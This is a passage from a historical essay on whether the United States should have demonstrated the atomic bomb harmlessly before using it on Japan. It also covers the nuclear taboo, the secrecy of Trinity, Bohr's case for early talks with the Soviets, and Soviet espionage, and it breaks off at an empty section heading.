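Stimson and Truman had agreed on 6 June to put the Russians off if they asked about atomic weapons. On 21 June the Interim Committee moved slightly closer to the panel's position. According to the Department of Energy, it concluded that Truman should tell the Soviets at the coming Potsdam conference that America had a new type of weapon and intended to use it on the Japanese. The committee did not adopt the panel's proposal to ask for suggestions. When Stimson quoted the panel's report in 1947, he included the paragraphs on military use and on the scientists' lack of special competence, but left out the one about informing the Allies.

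### What people in Tokyo would have seen

Neither the committee nor the panel left a study of how a harmless explosion would have looked to the Japanese. Yoshida and von Hippel examine two versions that they think the panel probably discussed. In the first, an aircraft explodes a bomb at night over the middle of Tokyo Bay, about 15 kilometres across. The blast might hit some fishing boats or coastal ships but would do no damage on land. Oppenheimer had told the committee on 31 May that the visual effect of a bomb would be tremendous, with a brilliant glow rising 10,000 to 20,000 feet.

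The brightest light from the explosion would have been brief. Yoshida and von Hippel write that a 20-kiloton fireball is brightest about 1.5 seconds after detonation and falls to a tenth of that brightness at about 8 seconds. Both times seem ten times too long, because the usual formula for an explosion in the air puts the main peak at about 0.15 seconds and the fall to a tenth within the first second. The correction strengthens their argument, because a minister would have had to be facing the bay at the right instant to see the brightest light. Anyone looking straight at the fireball without welder's glass, which the observers at Trinity had, might have gone blind.

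More people would have noticed a flash over the water near Tokyo, though. Groves (1945), in *The Test*, reported that the ball of fire at Trinity lasted several seconds and that people saw the light about 180 miles away. At night, much of the city would have seen the sky light up. At dawn or in daylight the flash would have been less striking, but the cloud would have been visible. One witness at Trinity could still see the column of smoke half an hour later as he drove away. By the next day there would have been nothing left to inspect, so the army could have told the cabinet whatever it liked about the explosion.

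The second version would have left evidence. A bomb exploded over the forested mountains within 50 kilometres of Tokyo would have produced a flash visible from the city, and felled and burned trees over an area 3 kilometres wide. Yoshida and von Hippel compare this to the much larger area of forest flattened in Siberia in 1908, when a rock from space exploded and left fallen trees that lay for decades. Japanese physicists could have measured the damage on site and estimated the size of the explosion.

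But a burnt circle of that width covers about seven square kilometres, and the fire raid of March 1945 had already burned about forty square kilometres of Tokyo. The atomic bomb was new in that one aircraft could cause such destruction with one bomb, and the burnt trees alone could not prove that. Someone in authority had to have seen the explosion or to believe the experts who examined the site.

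The same difficulty arose when the bombs were used on cities. Hiroshima and Nagasaki lay 700 and 950 kilometres from Tokyo, so Japan's leaders learned of the destruction through the army. According to Yoshida and von Hippel, the army's reports from the scene were accurate, but army leaders played them down and reportedly told the cabinet that a conventional bomb could have caused the Hiroshima explosion. A burst within sight of the capital would have been harder to explain away. Yoshida and von Hippel think it could "possibly" have done as much to end the war as the two distant bombings. They are more doubtful that a demonstration and an offer of control would have prevented the arms race, given Stalin's paranoia.

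### A weapon too special to use

The officials may have had another reason for avoiding a demonstration, though none of them gave it. Wellerstein has argued that if the United States had first displayed the bomb as something extraordinary, it would have found it much harder to drop one on a city afterwards. By staging a harmless display, the Americans would in effect have admitted that the bomb was more than another way of waging war. If they had then used it to kill tens of thousands of people, they would have crossed a line they had drawn themselves, and threatening to do so would have looked like blackmail.

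In the summer of 1945, American officials had not decided whether the atomic bomb was something new or comparable to existing bombing. Stimson and Marshall told the committee that atomic energy meant a new relationship of man to the universe. Yet the first reason Darrow attributed to Stimson treats the bomb as roughly equivalent to a large fire raid, which would have needed little special warning. Officials could hold both views as long as the weapon stayed secret.

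This difficulty would have served Franck's purposes, because a government that made the bomb harder for itself to use would have given other countries some reason to believe its promise of restraint. But it also would have given officials who wanted to keep the option of bombing Japan good reason to refuse a harmless demonstration, even if they accepted that it would impress everyone who saw it.

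### The Chicago poll

In July 1945 Compton asked the chemist Farrington Daniels, director of the Chicago laboratory, to find out what its scientists wanted. Daniels (1945) writes in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists* that he gave eight section chiefs a secret sheet of questions to show to their groups, and each person put the number of a preferred option in an envelope. The voting took one afternoon. Daniels left out the Argonne Laboratory and the Patent Division, and about two thirds of the remaining academic staff voted. According to Foreign Policy In Focus' *If They'd Listened to the Scientists*, the question referred only to "any new weapons that may develop" and how to use them in the war with Japan.

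| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Use the weapon in whatever way is militarily most effective in bringing a prompt surrender at the least cost to American forces | 23 | 15% |
| 2. Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| 3. Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
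| 4. Make a public experimental demonstration, but do not use the weapon in the war | 16 | 11% |
| 5. Keep the weapon as secret as possible and do not use it in the war | 3 | 2% |

The result depends on what the 69 people who chose "military demonstration" understood it to mean. Compton used the phrase for an attack on a real target, as does *The Manhattan Project*. On this reading, 61 per cent of the voters were willing to start with an attack, and 37 per cent wanted a harmless demonstration. If the 69 meant a burst over a bay or an empty hillside, 83 per cent wanted a harmless demonstration first. Morton allowed for both readings, and reported that about two thirds had voted for a preliminary demonstration "either on a military objective or an uninhabited locality".

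The words "full use" imply that a military demonstration was something less, but a first bomb on a naval base or a single city might also have counted as less than full use. A defender of the government could have argued that Hiroshima was the demonstration and the three days before Nagasaki were the renewed chance to surrender, though it is hard to believe that many of the 69 meant this. Compton seems to have read the result as support for using the bomb. Ptak reports that when Washington asked for his view on 23 July, Compton replied that he voted with the majority and that the bomb should be used, "but no more drastically than needed to bring surrender".

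Even in Franck's own laboratory, the question had become how to make Japan surrender, and the poll there did not offer the Franck proposal. The second and third options were both aimed at the Japanese. The fourth, which only 11 per cent chose, came closest to the proposal, but it ruled out using the bomb in the war and did not mention an agreement on control.

### Telling Japan the terms

Ralph Bard, the Under Secretary of the Navy, joined the rest of the Interim Committee in recommending an attack without warning, then changed his mind. In *Memorandum on the Use of S-1 Bomb*, dated 27 June, Bard (1945) asked that Japan be warned two or three days before the bomb was used. He also suggested that American envoys meet Japanese representatives somewhere on the China coast after the Potsdam conference. The envoys could describe Russia's position, give some information about atomic power, and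 pass on any assurances the president wished to make about the emperor and the treatment of Japan after surrender. Bard suspected that the Japanese were looking for a way out. He thought nobody in the country could judge the plan's chances with much confidence, and wrote that "the only way to find out is to try it out".

*A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), dated 17 July, asked Truman not to use atomic bombs unless he had published the surrender terms in detail and Japan, knowing them, had refused to surrender. Even then, it asked him to weigh the moral responsibilities before deciding, but it did not ask for a demonstration. Sixty-eight members of the Chicago laboratory signed it, or sixty-four by Morton's count. The petition argued that America's lead brought "the obligation of restraint", and that the United States would find it harder to bring the new forces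 under control if it broke that obligation.

Bard and Szilard both thought the Japanese might be more willing to surrender if they knew what would happen to them afterwards, which they could not learn from a demonstration. The officials at lunch had argued about how to frighten Japan's government. If Bard and Szilard were right, that government was also waiting for terms, and a more convincing explosion would have solved only part of the problem. Szilard's petition went to Washington through Army channels, and Truman apparently never saw it.

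## Bombing a city as a warning to the world

On 12 June 1945, Arthur Compton forwarded the Franck Report to Stimson with a covering letter. He urged Stimson to study the report, according to Burr, but he thought Franck's committee had overlooked that holding the bomb back might prolong the war and lead to more deaths. He also thought it had overlooked that, without a military demonstration, it might be "impossible to impress the world with the need for national sacrifices" for the sake of lasting security. He presumably meant that countries would have to give up some independence, for instance by letting foreign inspectors into their mines and factories. In his 1956 memoir, he wrote more bluntly that if the United States did not use the bomb in that war, the world would have "no adequate warning" of what to expect in another.

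Compton and Franck both wanted an international agreement and expected an attack to horrify people. Franck and colleagues thought a "wave of horror and repulsion" would turn other countries against the United States, whereas Compton hoped it would turn them against war.

### Teller and Conant

Leo Szilard had tried to persuade Edward Teller, a physicist at Los Alamos, to oppose immediate military use of the bomb. Teller (1945) refused in *Edward Teller's Reply to Szilard's Request*. He saw no chance of outlawing any single weapon, because countries would use a decisive one in a real conflict despite any agreement. He thought the only hope was to get rid of war, and that for this the public needed to know what the scientists had made. He wrote that "for this purpose actual combat use might even be the best thing".

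Teller was less sure of this than Compton, and pressed harder for an end to secrecy. He also thought that building the bomb did not entitle scientists to a say in its use, and that the decision belonged to the people as a whole. But the people could not decide about the first attack if they only learned of the bomb from that attack.

Wellerstein (2012), in *Martian perspectives*, writes that Teller sent Oppenheimer a copy of the letter, with a note saying he believed they agreed on the main points. Half a century later, Teller decided that the scientists should have worked out how to demonstrate the bomb over Tokyo and given Truman the plan. Wellerstein adds that nobody on the project put any technical effort into planning such a demonstration. Officials were therefore comparing a detailed plan for destroying a city with an undeveloped suggestion.

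James Conant seems to have changed his mind before the war ended. In September 1944, he and Vannevar Bush urged Stimson to demonstrate the first bomb to the Japanese before using it against them, according to a 1963 newspaper story, *Secret Revealed After 18 Years*. By June 1945, Conant had joined the rest of the Interim Committee in recommending an attack without warning. In a February 1947 letter to the broadcaster Raymond Swing, Stimson recalled that one of Conant's main reasons was that only the bomb's actual use would awaken the world to the need to abolish war.

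This is good evidence that Conant held the view, but it dates from a time when both men were defending the bombings. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Stimson on the Bomb* says that Conant had urged Stimson to answer the critics. The Harvard Crimson's *Conant Warns of Atom War* reported that in public that month, Conant drew on Stimson's published article and gave military reasons for the attack. He also asked Americans to avoid "hysterical reactions" from dwelling only on the devastation of atomic war. The request is odd because he had expected the devastation to teach people something, although he may have thought they had already learned it.

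### Warning the world and ending the war

The Target Committee (1945), whose planners chose the targets, also discussed how to impress other countries as well as Japan at its meetings on 10 and 11 May. It saw an advantage in Kyoto because the city's educated population would be better able to appreciate the weapon's significance. Hiroshima was the right size, and the nearby hills might focus the blast, so one bomb could destroy a large part of the city. The emperor's palace was the most famous target but had the least strategic value, and the committee did not recommend it.

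None of this shows that the committee shared Compton's hopes. It wanted other countries to recognise how important the bomb was, but the minutes do not mention international control, and recognition could also have served to intimidate the Soviet Union. The committee also chose cities because a bomb aimed at a small, isolated military target might miss and be wasted. Malloy, in *'The Rules of Civilized Warfare'*, finds that officials in Washington at first discussed using the bomb on a military target, and that the assumption that it would be used on a city apparently arose at Los Alamos in 1943 and 1944. Compton was therefore giving a new reason for a choice that others had already made.

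Officials' orders fit the aim of forcing a surrender much better than the aim of warning the world. *Four Days in May* describes the July directive to the air force, under which crews were to drop the first bomb and any that followed as soon as they were ready, without further orders. If officials had mainly wanted to warn the world, one city would probably have been enough, and they would have had an offer of international control ready to announce.

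Historians give the warning motive little weight in explaining the government's decision. Burr lists thirteen disputed questions about the bombings, and none is about warning the world. Historians mainly argue over how far Truman's advisers wanted to intimidate the Soviet Union. Gar Alperovitz thinks this mattered most to them. Barton Bernstein thinks that Truman never questioned the assumption that the United States would use the bomb, and that any leverage over Moscow was a bonus. The hope of warning the world helps explain why some scientific advisers supported the attack, but there is little evidence that it influenced Truman. Stimson ended his 1947 article by writing that the bombs had made it clear there must never be another war, but he presented this as a lesson of the bombings rather than a reason for them.

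### The argument in steps

None of these men set the case out in full, but it runs roughly as follows:

1. People discount a danger until they have seen it do harm.
2. The first atomic bombs are small.
3. Later ones will be far larger.
4. Without an early horror to deter them, countries will sooner or later use the larger bombs on each other.

The predictions about size were correct. The Target Committee planned for a uranium bomb equal to 5,000 to 15,000 tons of TNT and a plutonium bomb equal to only 700 to 5,000 tons. The bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki exploded with the force of about 15,000 and 21,000 tons. The Bravo test in 1954 reached about 15 million tons, a thousand times as much as the Hiroshima bomb. But the first bombs were small only compared with later ones. Estimates of the number of people they had killed by the end of 1945 range from about 110,000 to 210,000.

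Szilard drew the opposite conclusion from the same forecast. His July petition, which Wellerstein quotes, warned that there was "almost no limit to the destructive power" of future bombs, and that the first country to use one might open the door to devastation on an unimaginable scale. He thought other governments would treat an attack as a precedent, while Compton thought they would treat it as a warning. Governments could do both, so the forecast of larger bombs doesn't show which man was right.

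The history of poison gas gives some support to the idea that people learn from seeing harm. Franck's committee had noted that many Americans opposed using gas on Japan, and American Heritage suggests that memories of mustard gas in the First World War may have been one reason. But the horror of that war did not stop Italy from using gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s or Japan from using it in China, and neither victim could retaliate in kind.

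The bombing of Hiroshima also did not show people elsewhere what it had done to its victims. Occupation authorities censored Japanese reporting, and many Americans and Britons at first imagined a spectacular weapon that killed quickly and cleanly. According to American Heritage, approval of the bomb halved within two years as people learned about the civilian deaths and radiation sickness. That may overstate the change, since the share of people telling Gallup that the bomb's development was a good thing fell only from 69 per cent in 1945 to 55 per cent in 1947. Either way, much of the warning that Compton expected the attack to give came from later reporting. John Hersey's *Hiroshima*, which described six survivors, did not appear until August 1946.

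### The evidence for a lasting inhibition

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki. In her 2007 book *The Nuclear Taboo*, the political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues that fear of retaliation cannot fully explain this. The United States did not use the bomb in Korea, Vietnam or the 1991 Gulf War, though its opponents on the battlefield had no nuclear weapons. She attributes part of this restraint to a taboo, a prohibition that people feel bound to follow without weighing the pros and cons each time.

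Some of the inhibition appeared almost immediately. On 10 August 1945, the day after the attack on Nagasaki, Truman told his cabinet that he had ordered the atomic bombing stopped. According to the diary of Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, Truman said that the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible. In *The Most Awful Responsibility*, Wellerstein connects this with Truman's own diary from July, which said that the target would be "a purely military one". If Truman believed this, as Wellerstein argues, he learned that it was wrong from the destruction of Hiroshima and not from his briefings.

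By March 1953, President Dwight Eisenhower and his Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, had agreed privately that they had to destroy the taboo on atomic weapons. The taboo evidently existed a year before the Bravo test made fallout notorious. Long afterwards, Eisenhower recalled rejecting a proposal to use atomic bombs in Vietnam in 1954 because the United States could not use "those awful things" against Asians twice in less than ten years. His memory may not be exact after so long, but the objection makes sense only because of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

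In Tannenwald's account, the taboo grew over the decades after the bombings and had other causes besides them, including protest movements, governments without nuclear weapons and debates at the United Nations. Leaders also had reasons for restraint apart from the taboo. They worried about alliances and Soviet retaliation, and in Korea and Vietnam they often lacked suitable targets.

### What surveys have found

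In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino tested how strong the taboo was among the American public. They told a representative sample that al-Qaeda was building a nuclear weapon in a laboratory in Syria, and asked whether the United States should destroy it with nuclear or conventional missiles. In the scenario, either strike would kill about 1,000 civilians. They randomly varied the conventional strike's chance of success and kept the nuclear strike's at 90 per cent.

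In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), Sagan and Valentino asked survey respondents to imagine a war that began when Iran attacked an American ship and killed 2,403 people, the same number as at Pearl Harbor. Respondents could choose a ground campaign in which about 20,000 Americans would die or an attack on Mashhad, Iran's second-largest city, meant to shock the government into surrender. Different groups read about different weapons and numbers of deaths.

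| Study | Attack offered | Share who preferred it |
|---|---|---|
| Press, Sagan and Valentino | Nuclear, when a conventional strike is equally likely to work | About 19% |
| Press, Sagan and Valentino | Nuclear, when a conventional strike has a 70% chance | About 39% |
| Press, Sagan and Valentino | Nuclear, when a conventional strike has a 45% chance | About 51% |
| Sagan and Valentino | Nuclear, killing 100,000 Iranian civilians | About 56% |
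| Sagan and Valentino | Nuclear, killing two million Iranian civilians | About 48% |
| Sagan and Valentino | Conventional, killing 100,000 Iranian civilians | About 67% |

Most people avoided the nuclear option when it had no advantage, but many changed their minds when it worked better or saved American soldiers. Their reluctance looks more like a preference than a taboo. Opponents of nuclear use in the Syrian case seemed to be motivated mainly by fear of setting a precedent that others might follow against the United States or its allies.

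Later studies are more mixed. Janina Dill, Sagan and Valentino (2022) found that many people in Britain, France and Israel would also support nuclear use in some circumstances. Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery (2020) repeated the question about conventional bombing of an Iranian city and concluded that support depended heavily on how researchers asked it. They thought most Americans would probably oppose such an attack if the public debate included legal and ethical objections. Lisa Koch and Matthew Wells (2021) found that support for a nuclear strike fell when people read vivid details of its effects. Their result supports Compton's view that people discount harm they cannot picture, but it also suggests that a good description can help them picture it.

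These experiments, conducted seventy years after Hiroshima, measure what citizens say about imaginary wars. They are weak evidence about presidents, who would have to give the order, and about the 1950s, when memories were fresh. But they count against the idea that the bombings taught the public a permanent lesson.

### Why nobody can settle the question

Whether Hiroshima prevented something worse depends on what would have happened without it. The United States might have dropped its first bomb in Korea, perhaps alongside many others. Or governments might have become more reluctant to use the weapon with each year that nobody had, and the later tests might have frightened them enough to prevent its use. Both are plausible, and historians cannot use the records from after 1945 to decide between them, because every leader who left those records already knew about Hiroshima. Yoshida and von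 Hippel ask whether restraint in 1945 would have created an equally strong taboo. They answer "Perhaps not" and add that nobody will ever know for sure.

The absence of nuclear war since Nagasaki is also a single case, and it might owe a good deal to luck, for instance in the Cuban missile crisis. A nuclear war tomorrow would make Hiroshima look much less effective as a warning, even though nothing about 1945 would have changed.

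### Killing some people to teach others

Even if the bombing worked as a warning, it killed people the warning was not meant for, including children who had no influence over uranium mines or Soviet policy. In 1956, the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe protested against Oxford's honorary degree for Truman, arguing that choosing to kill innocent people as a means to an end is always murder. She was responding to the argument that the bombings were justified because they shortened the war, but her objection applies even more clearly to Compton's second reason, under which the victims were killed to warn people in other countries.

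Defenders of the bombing could reply that the United States was going to attack anyway. Fire raids were already killing large numbers of civilians, and Stimson called the atomic attacks the "least abhorrent choice" for ending the war. On this view, any lesson for the world was a side effect. But then the lesson cannot also be a reason to bomb a city rather than a desert. If it was the deciding reason for Compton or Conant, they accepted killing people in order to teach others.

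The other reply is that the warning could save far more people than it killed. Suppose, leaving aside the war with Japan, that bombing a city kills 100,000 people whom a harmless demonstration would spare, and that a later nuclear war would kill ten million. The attack then saves lives on average if it lowers the chance of that war by more than one percentage point. That threshold is low, which helps explain why humane people found the argument attractive. But they had no way to estimate how much the attack would change the chance of war, and if Szilard was right about precedent, it made a later war more likely.

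The men who made the argument were uneasy about it. On the day of the Hiroshima bombing, Conant did not doubt the decision but felt a certain dread, according to Literary Hub's *From Triumph to Terror*. Teller told Szilard that he had no hope of clearing his conscience, and asked whether Szilard and his friends thought it was a crime to keep working.

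## The Trinity test and what a secret test tells rivals

Compton wanted the whole world to learn from Hiroshima. Three weeks earlier, on 16 July 1945, the Manhattan Project had exploded an atomic bomb in New Mexico and kept it secret from nearly everyone. Within a week, this Trinity test had changed how Truman dealt with Stalin at the Potsdam conference, though nobody had intended it to persuade a foreign government. The test also bears on the fourth premise of the demonstration argument, that showing a weapon gains more than it gives away. Soviet spies had been reporting on the bomb for years, so how much an explosion would give away depended on what Soviet leaders didn't already know.

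### A test with a closed audience

The project had developed two kinds of bomb. The simpler one fired one piece of uranium into another, as in a gun. The other used explosives to squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides at once, and its designers were much less sure of it. Isegoria's *At no time was there any idea of testing the gun-type bomb* (2025) reprints a passage from General Groves's memoir in which he recalled that the project only ever planned to test the plutonium design. The Hiroshima bomb was the uranium type, which nobody had exploded before.

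The plutonium bomb worked more efficiently than many had predicted, according to *Who Approved the Trinity Test* (Anders, 1988). In his report to Stimson two days after the test, Groves put the energy at 15,000 to 20,000 tons of TNT, an estimate he called conservative. Later estimates range from about 21,000 to 25,000 tons. Half a mile away, the blast tore a seventy-foot steel tower from its concrete foundations and left it flat on the ground. Groves wrote that he no longer considered the Pentagon a safe shelter from such a bomb.

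His deputy, General Thomas Farrell, watched from a shelter 10,000 yards away and wrote that the effects "had to be witnessed to be realized", which supports the case for a demonstration. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, also watched the test. He was passing the bomb's design to Soviet intelligence.

The Army's statement about an exploding ammunition magazine added that the weather might carry gas from damaged shells. This gave the Army an excuse to evacuate a few civilians if radioactive dust fell on them. The Office of Censorship limited newspapers to that statement and some short eyewitness reports. Around midnight, at Albuquerque airport, Farrell overheard an employee marvel at what a few exploding bombs could do and say how dreadful they must be for a city under attack. The employee evidently believed the cover story, and a foreign agent with only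 the local newspapers would have learned little more.

### How the news reached Potsdam

Stimson first heard the result in a coded cable that Harrison (1945) sent from Washington on the evening of 16 July. It began "Operated on this morning," and Harrison reported that the results already exceeded expectations. Harrison then sent a second coded message, and Stimson noted on 18 July that Truman was "highly delighted". Neither cable contained much detail. Groves's full report arrived by courier on 21 July, and Stimson read it aloud to Truman and Byrnes that afternoon. According to Stimson's diary, the president was "tremendously pepped up" and said the report gave him an entirely new feeling of confidence.

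Churchill noticed that Truman was behaving differently before he knew why. According to a Stimson diary entry reprinted in the State Department's *Editor's Note*, Churchill said that Truman had come to the previous day's meeting "a changed man" and had "told the Russians just where they got on and off". After reading the report himself, Churchill no longer worried about telling the Russians about the bomb and was inclined to use it as an argument in the negotiations.

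None of these men had seen the explosion, but a written report convinced them, even though Farrell thought words were inadequate to describe it. They trusted Groves and had been waiting for the result of a two-billion-dollar programme, and a foreign government would have had neither reason to believe the report.

These diary entries show Truman refusing some Soviet demands more firmly, but they don't show that Stalin conceded anything as a result. Truman had not yet mentioned the bomb to Stalin, so it was unlikely to win concessions as a threat.

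Trinity more clearly reduced the Americans' desire for Soviet help against Japan. A chronology from Stanford University quotes Truman's diary for 17 July, in which he looked forward to Stalin's joining the war on 15 August and added "Fini Japs when that comes about". The next day, he expected Japan to give up before the Russians came in (Truman, 1945, *Truman's Diary Entry, 18 Jul 1945*). By 24 July, according to an assistant's journal, Byrnes was hoping that Japan would surrender after an atomic attack and that Russia would "not get in so much on the kill". The test had persuaded the American government that it needed its ally less, which was a poor start for sharing control of the bomb. Niels Bohr had warned a year earlier against waiting until the bomb was finished.

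### Bohr's case for speaking first

Bohr, a Danish physicist, escaped from occupied Denmark in the autumn of 1943 and joined the British contingent on the Manhattan Project. He wanted Britain and the United States to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before anyone used it, and preferably before it was built. He later published parts of his wartime memoranda in his *Open Letter to the United Nations* (Bohr, 1950).

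Bohr argued that any American advantage would be temporary because physicists everywhere knew the basic principles. An agreement would have to open factories and military preparations to inspection, and no country would accept this unless it trusted the others to do the same. In 1944 the powers were still allies, and the United States could raise the matter as a shared problem. Once the bomb was finished, the same proposal would come from a country that could destroy its partner's cities. In March 1945 he wrote that delay might give the approach "the appearance of an attempt at coercion", to which no great nation would submit.

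Bohr thought governments could hold early talks without giving away technical secrets. They would ask one another only what each would do if the known prospects of atomic physics came true. Franck's committee later wanted to present the bomb and the offer together. By Bohr's reasoning, the explosion would have made the offer sound like a threat even if it hurt nobody, so the talks had to come first.

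Bohr took the idea to Churchill and Roosevelt. Aaserud (2006), in *Niels Bohr's mission for an 'open world'*, calls Bohr's meeting with Churchill on 16 May 1944 "a disaster". A colleague had worried beforehand that Churchill would not understand Bohr's "inarticulate whisper". Churchill was preparing for the Normandy landings and spent much of the meeting talking to his science adviser about other things. Roosevelt saw Bohr on 26 August, strongly appreciated his ideas and promised to raise them with Churchill.

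The two leaders met at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park in September and agreed on the opposite. *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (Roosevelt and Churchill, 1944, reprinted by Atomic Archive) states that the suggestion to tell the world about the project, with a view to international control, "is not accepted". They also ordered enquiries into Bohr's activities to make sure that he leaked nothing to the Russians. Aaserud attributes their suspicion mainly to a letter from the physicist Peter Kapitza inviting Bohr to the Soviet Union, which Bohr had declined with the help of the British secret service. Churchill wrote to his adviser that Bohr ought to be confined, or at least made to see that he was "very near the edge of mortal crimes". Few Americans knew about the agreement. After Roosevelt's death, officials had no authenticated copy, so Churchill sent Stimson a photograph of it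 at Potsdam (*Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*).

Bohr was too confident about the response. He thought that an understanding "could hardly fail to result" once governments had considered the alternative, but a suspicious government could have listened politely and carried on building its own bomb, as Stalin might well have done. Still, the Americans would have given away little by approaching Stalin early, because he already knew about the project, and it would have removed his grievance about their silence. By September 1945, after the bombings, Stimson had come to agree with much of this. In his *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman*, he advised against delaying the approach to Russia or demanding internal reforms in return.

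### What Truman told Stalin

Truman decided on 18 July to tell Stalin something about the bomb. He was unsure when, but thought the end of the conference would be best. Churchill's note on their conversation, in another State Department *Editor's Note*, records that he advised Truman to link the news to the test. Truman would then have a good answer if Stalin asked, "Why did you not tell us this before?" They agreed to reveal that the weapon existed but refuse to give any details.

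After the session of 24 July, at about half past seven in the evening, Truman walked round the table to Stalin without his own interpreter, to make the news look unimportant. Nobody kept an official record. The State Department's *Editor's Note* on the exchange collects four American and British recollections. Truman remembered casually mentioning "a new weapon of unusual destructive force". Byrnes recalled Truman describing a new bomb and saying America planned to use it very soon unless Japan surrendered. None of the four accounts has Truman saying the weapon was atomic. They agree that Stalin asked no questions, and Truman and Byrnes both recalled Stalin saying he was glad to hear of it.

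Byrnes may not have wanted Stalin to grasp the bomb's potential. He told the historian Herbert Feis in 1958 that Stalin might have hurried into the war with Japan if he had. Truman thought that Stalin had not understood, and wrote so on the back of a photograph of the conference, according to the Department of Energy's *Potsdam Note*. In his diary the next day, he called it a good thing for the world that Stalin's crowd had not discovered the bomb (DocsTeach, 1945).

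Macmillan's *What Happened at Potsdam*, the opening of historian Michael Gordin's 2009 book *Red Cloud at Dawn*, gives the Soviet side. The foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, recalled that the Soviet delegation understood at once that Truman meant an atomic bomb. Marshal Georgy Zhukov took Truman's remark as attempted blackmail. He remembered Stalin telling Molotov that evening that they must talk to Igor Kurchatov, the scientific director of the Soviet bomb project, about speeding up the work. These memoirs deserve some caution, since Molotov, for instance, said he was present at a conversation where nobody else noticed him.

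Gordin also quotes Tsuyoshi Hasegawa's view that Stalin learned chiefly that Truman was withholding information. Truman had given Stalin a hint of success but earned no credit for candour. Oppenheimer thought this had already damaged the chances of international control.

### What Soviet leaders already knew

American secrecy had revealed the project. According to a review of David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb*, the young physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that articles on nuclear subjects had vanished from American journals and concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb. By then Soviet physicists had done some of the theory. Holloway said in an interview for the Nuclear Museum that an unpublished Soviet paper of 1941 had estimated that a bomb would need kilograms of uranium, not tons. In September 1942, the State Defense Committee's *On the Organization of Work on Uranium* ordered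 the Academy of Sciences to resume research and report by April 1943 on whether a uranium bomb was possible.

Soviet spies revealed far more about Trinity than Truman later told Stalin. The NKGB's *Letter from the USSR People's Commissar for State Security* (1945), dated 10 July, told the secret police chief Lavrenty Beria that the Americans planned their first test that month. It described the main parts of the plutonium bomb, estimated American stocks of bomb material, and predicted an explosion of 5,000 tons of TNT. The test date it gave was six days early, and the predicted yield was at most a third of the actual one. Russian editors think Beria probably gave Stalin the news before Stalin left for Potsdam on 16 July, though they have no direct proof.

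Yet this information had not led to a crash programme. In an article on Holloway's book, the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995) reports that Stalin, Beria and Molotov were well informed but felt no urgency even on the eve of Trinity. A KGB officer said that Beria doubted what his own agents told him. Kurchatov believed the intelligence but could not tell his colleagues where it came from, so he presented it in seminars as suggestions for promising research.

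Soviet work on the bomb sped up after Hiroshima. On 20 August, two weeks after the attack, the State Defense Committee (1945) put Beria in charge of a Special Committee with power over all uranium work, from mines in Bulgaria and Czechoslovakia to the building of a bomb. The Special Committee's projects were exempt from the usual controls on staff, and no outside body could ask for information about them. The State Defense Committee also ordered Beria to organise more spying on the bomb. Beria (1945) reported in *Beria's Cover Memo to Stalin on Niels Bohr* that he sent agents to Copenhagen that autumn, on a pretext, to question Bohr, whom Churchill had wanted to lock up.

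It is hard to say how much of this acceleration Hiroshima caused, because the war was ending at the same time. Goncharov, Komov and Stepanov, in *The Russian Nuclear Declassification Project*, write that the events of 1945 forced the speed-up, but also note that the war had absorbed all the country's resources. But no comparable decree had been issued in the three months since Germany left the war, which suggests that peace alone was not enough. According to the New York Review of Books, there is some doubt about whether Stalin understood Truman's hint at Potsdam, but none that he understood Hiroshima. The documents support the view that Hiroshima mattered more, since only memoirs connect Truman's remark with the speed-up.

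### Three kinds of knowledge

A rival can learn that a project exists, that the device works, and how to build it. Soviet leaders learned these three things at different times and from different sources.

| Source | That a project exists | That the bomb works | How to build it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing American papers, by 1942 | A strong hint | No | No |
| Espionage, 1941 to 1945 | Yes | Predicted, but Beria had doubts | Yes, including the plutonium bomb's design |
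| Trinity and Truman's remark, July 1945 | Nothing new | Yes for the witnesses, a hint for Stalin | No |
| Hiroshima, August 1945 | Yes, for everyone | Yes, for everyone | No |
| The Smyth Report, August 1945 | Yes, with its scale and history | Shows which production methods succeeded | In outline, without the bomb's design |

American officials considered early on what an enemy could learn from the bomb. Byers (2002), in *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb*, quotes minutes from May 1943 in which they wanted to use the first bomb over deep water, so that a dud would be hard to salvage. A salvaged dud would have shown an enemy how the Americans had tried to build a bomb, though not that the bomb worked. The officials preferred a Japanese target partly because they thought the Japanese were less likely than the Germans to learn from it.

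The US government itself published information about the bomb in the Smyth Report, a public account of the project that the Princeton physicist Henry Smyth wrote for the Army. The Army released it on 12 August 1945, six days after Hiroshima. Groves wanted it to set a clear limit on what project scientists could discuss. The report explained in general terms how the Americans had separated uranium and made plutonium in reactors, but left out how the plutonium bomb worked. Planners in other countries learned that several production routes had succeeded, so they could stop worrying that they might build a whole factory around a method that didn't work. A Russian translation followed within months. Gordin argues that the report had an advantage over stolen documents because any Soviet engineer could read it, whereas only a few trusted people could see the intelligence.

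The largest measurable time saving came from knowing the bomb's design. In June 1946 Soviet leaders ordered copies of both American bombs, and Goncharov and colleagues write that the stolen designs made the short schedule possible. Soviet scientists still had to check everything with their own experiments. The plutonium bomb was due for testing by 1 January 1948, but they exploded it twenty months late, in August 1949. Uranium was scarce, and having the designs did not provide any. Holloway's book suggests that without espionage the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952, so the spies saved roughly two or three years. No comparable estimate exists for the Smyth Report or for proof of feasibility.

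### What proof of feasibility gave away

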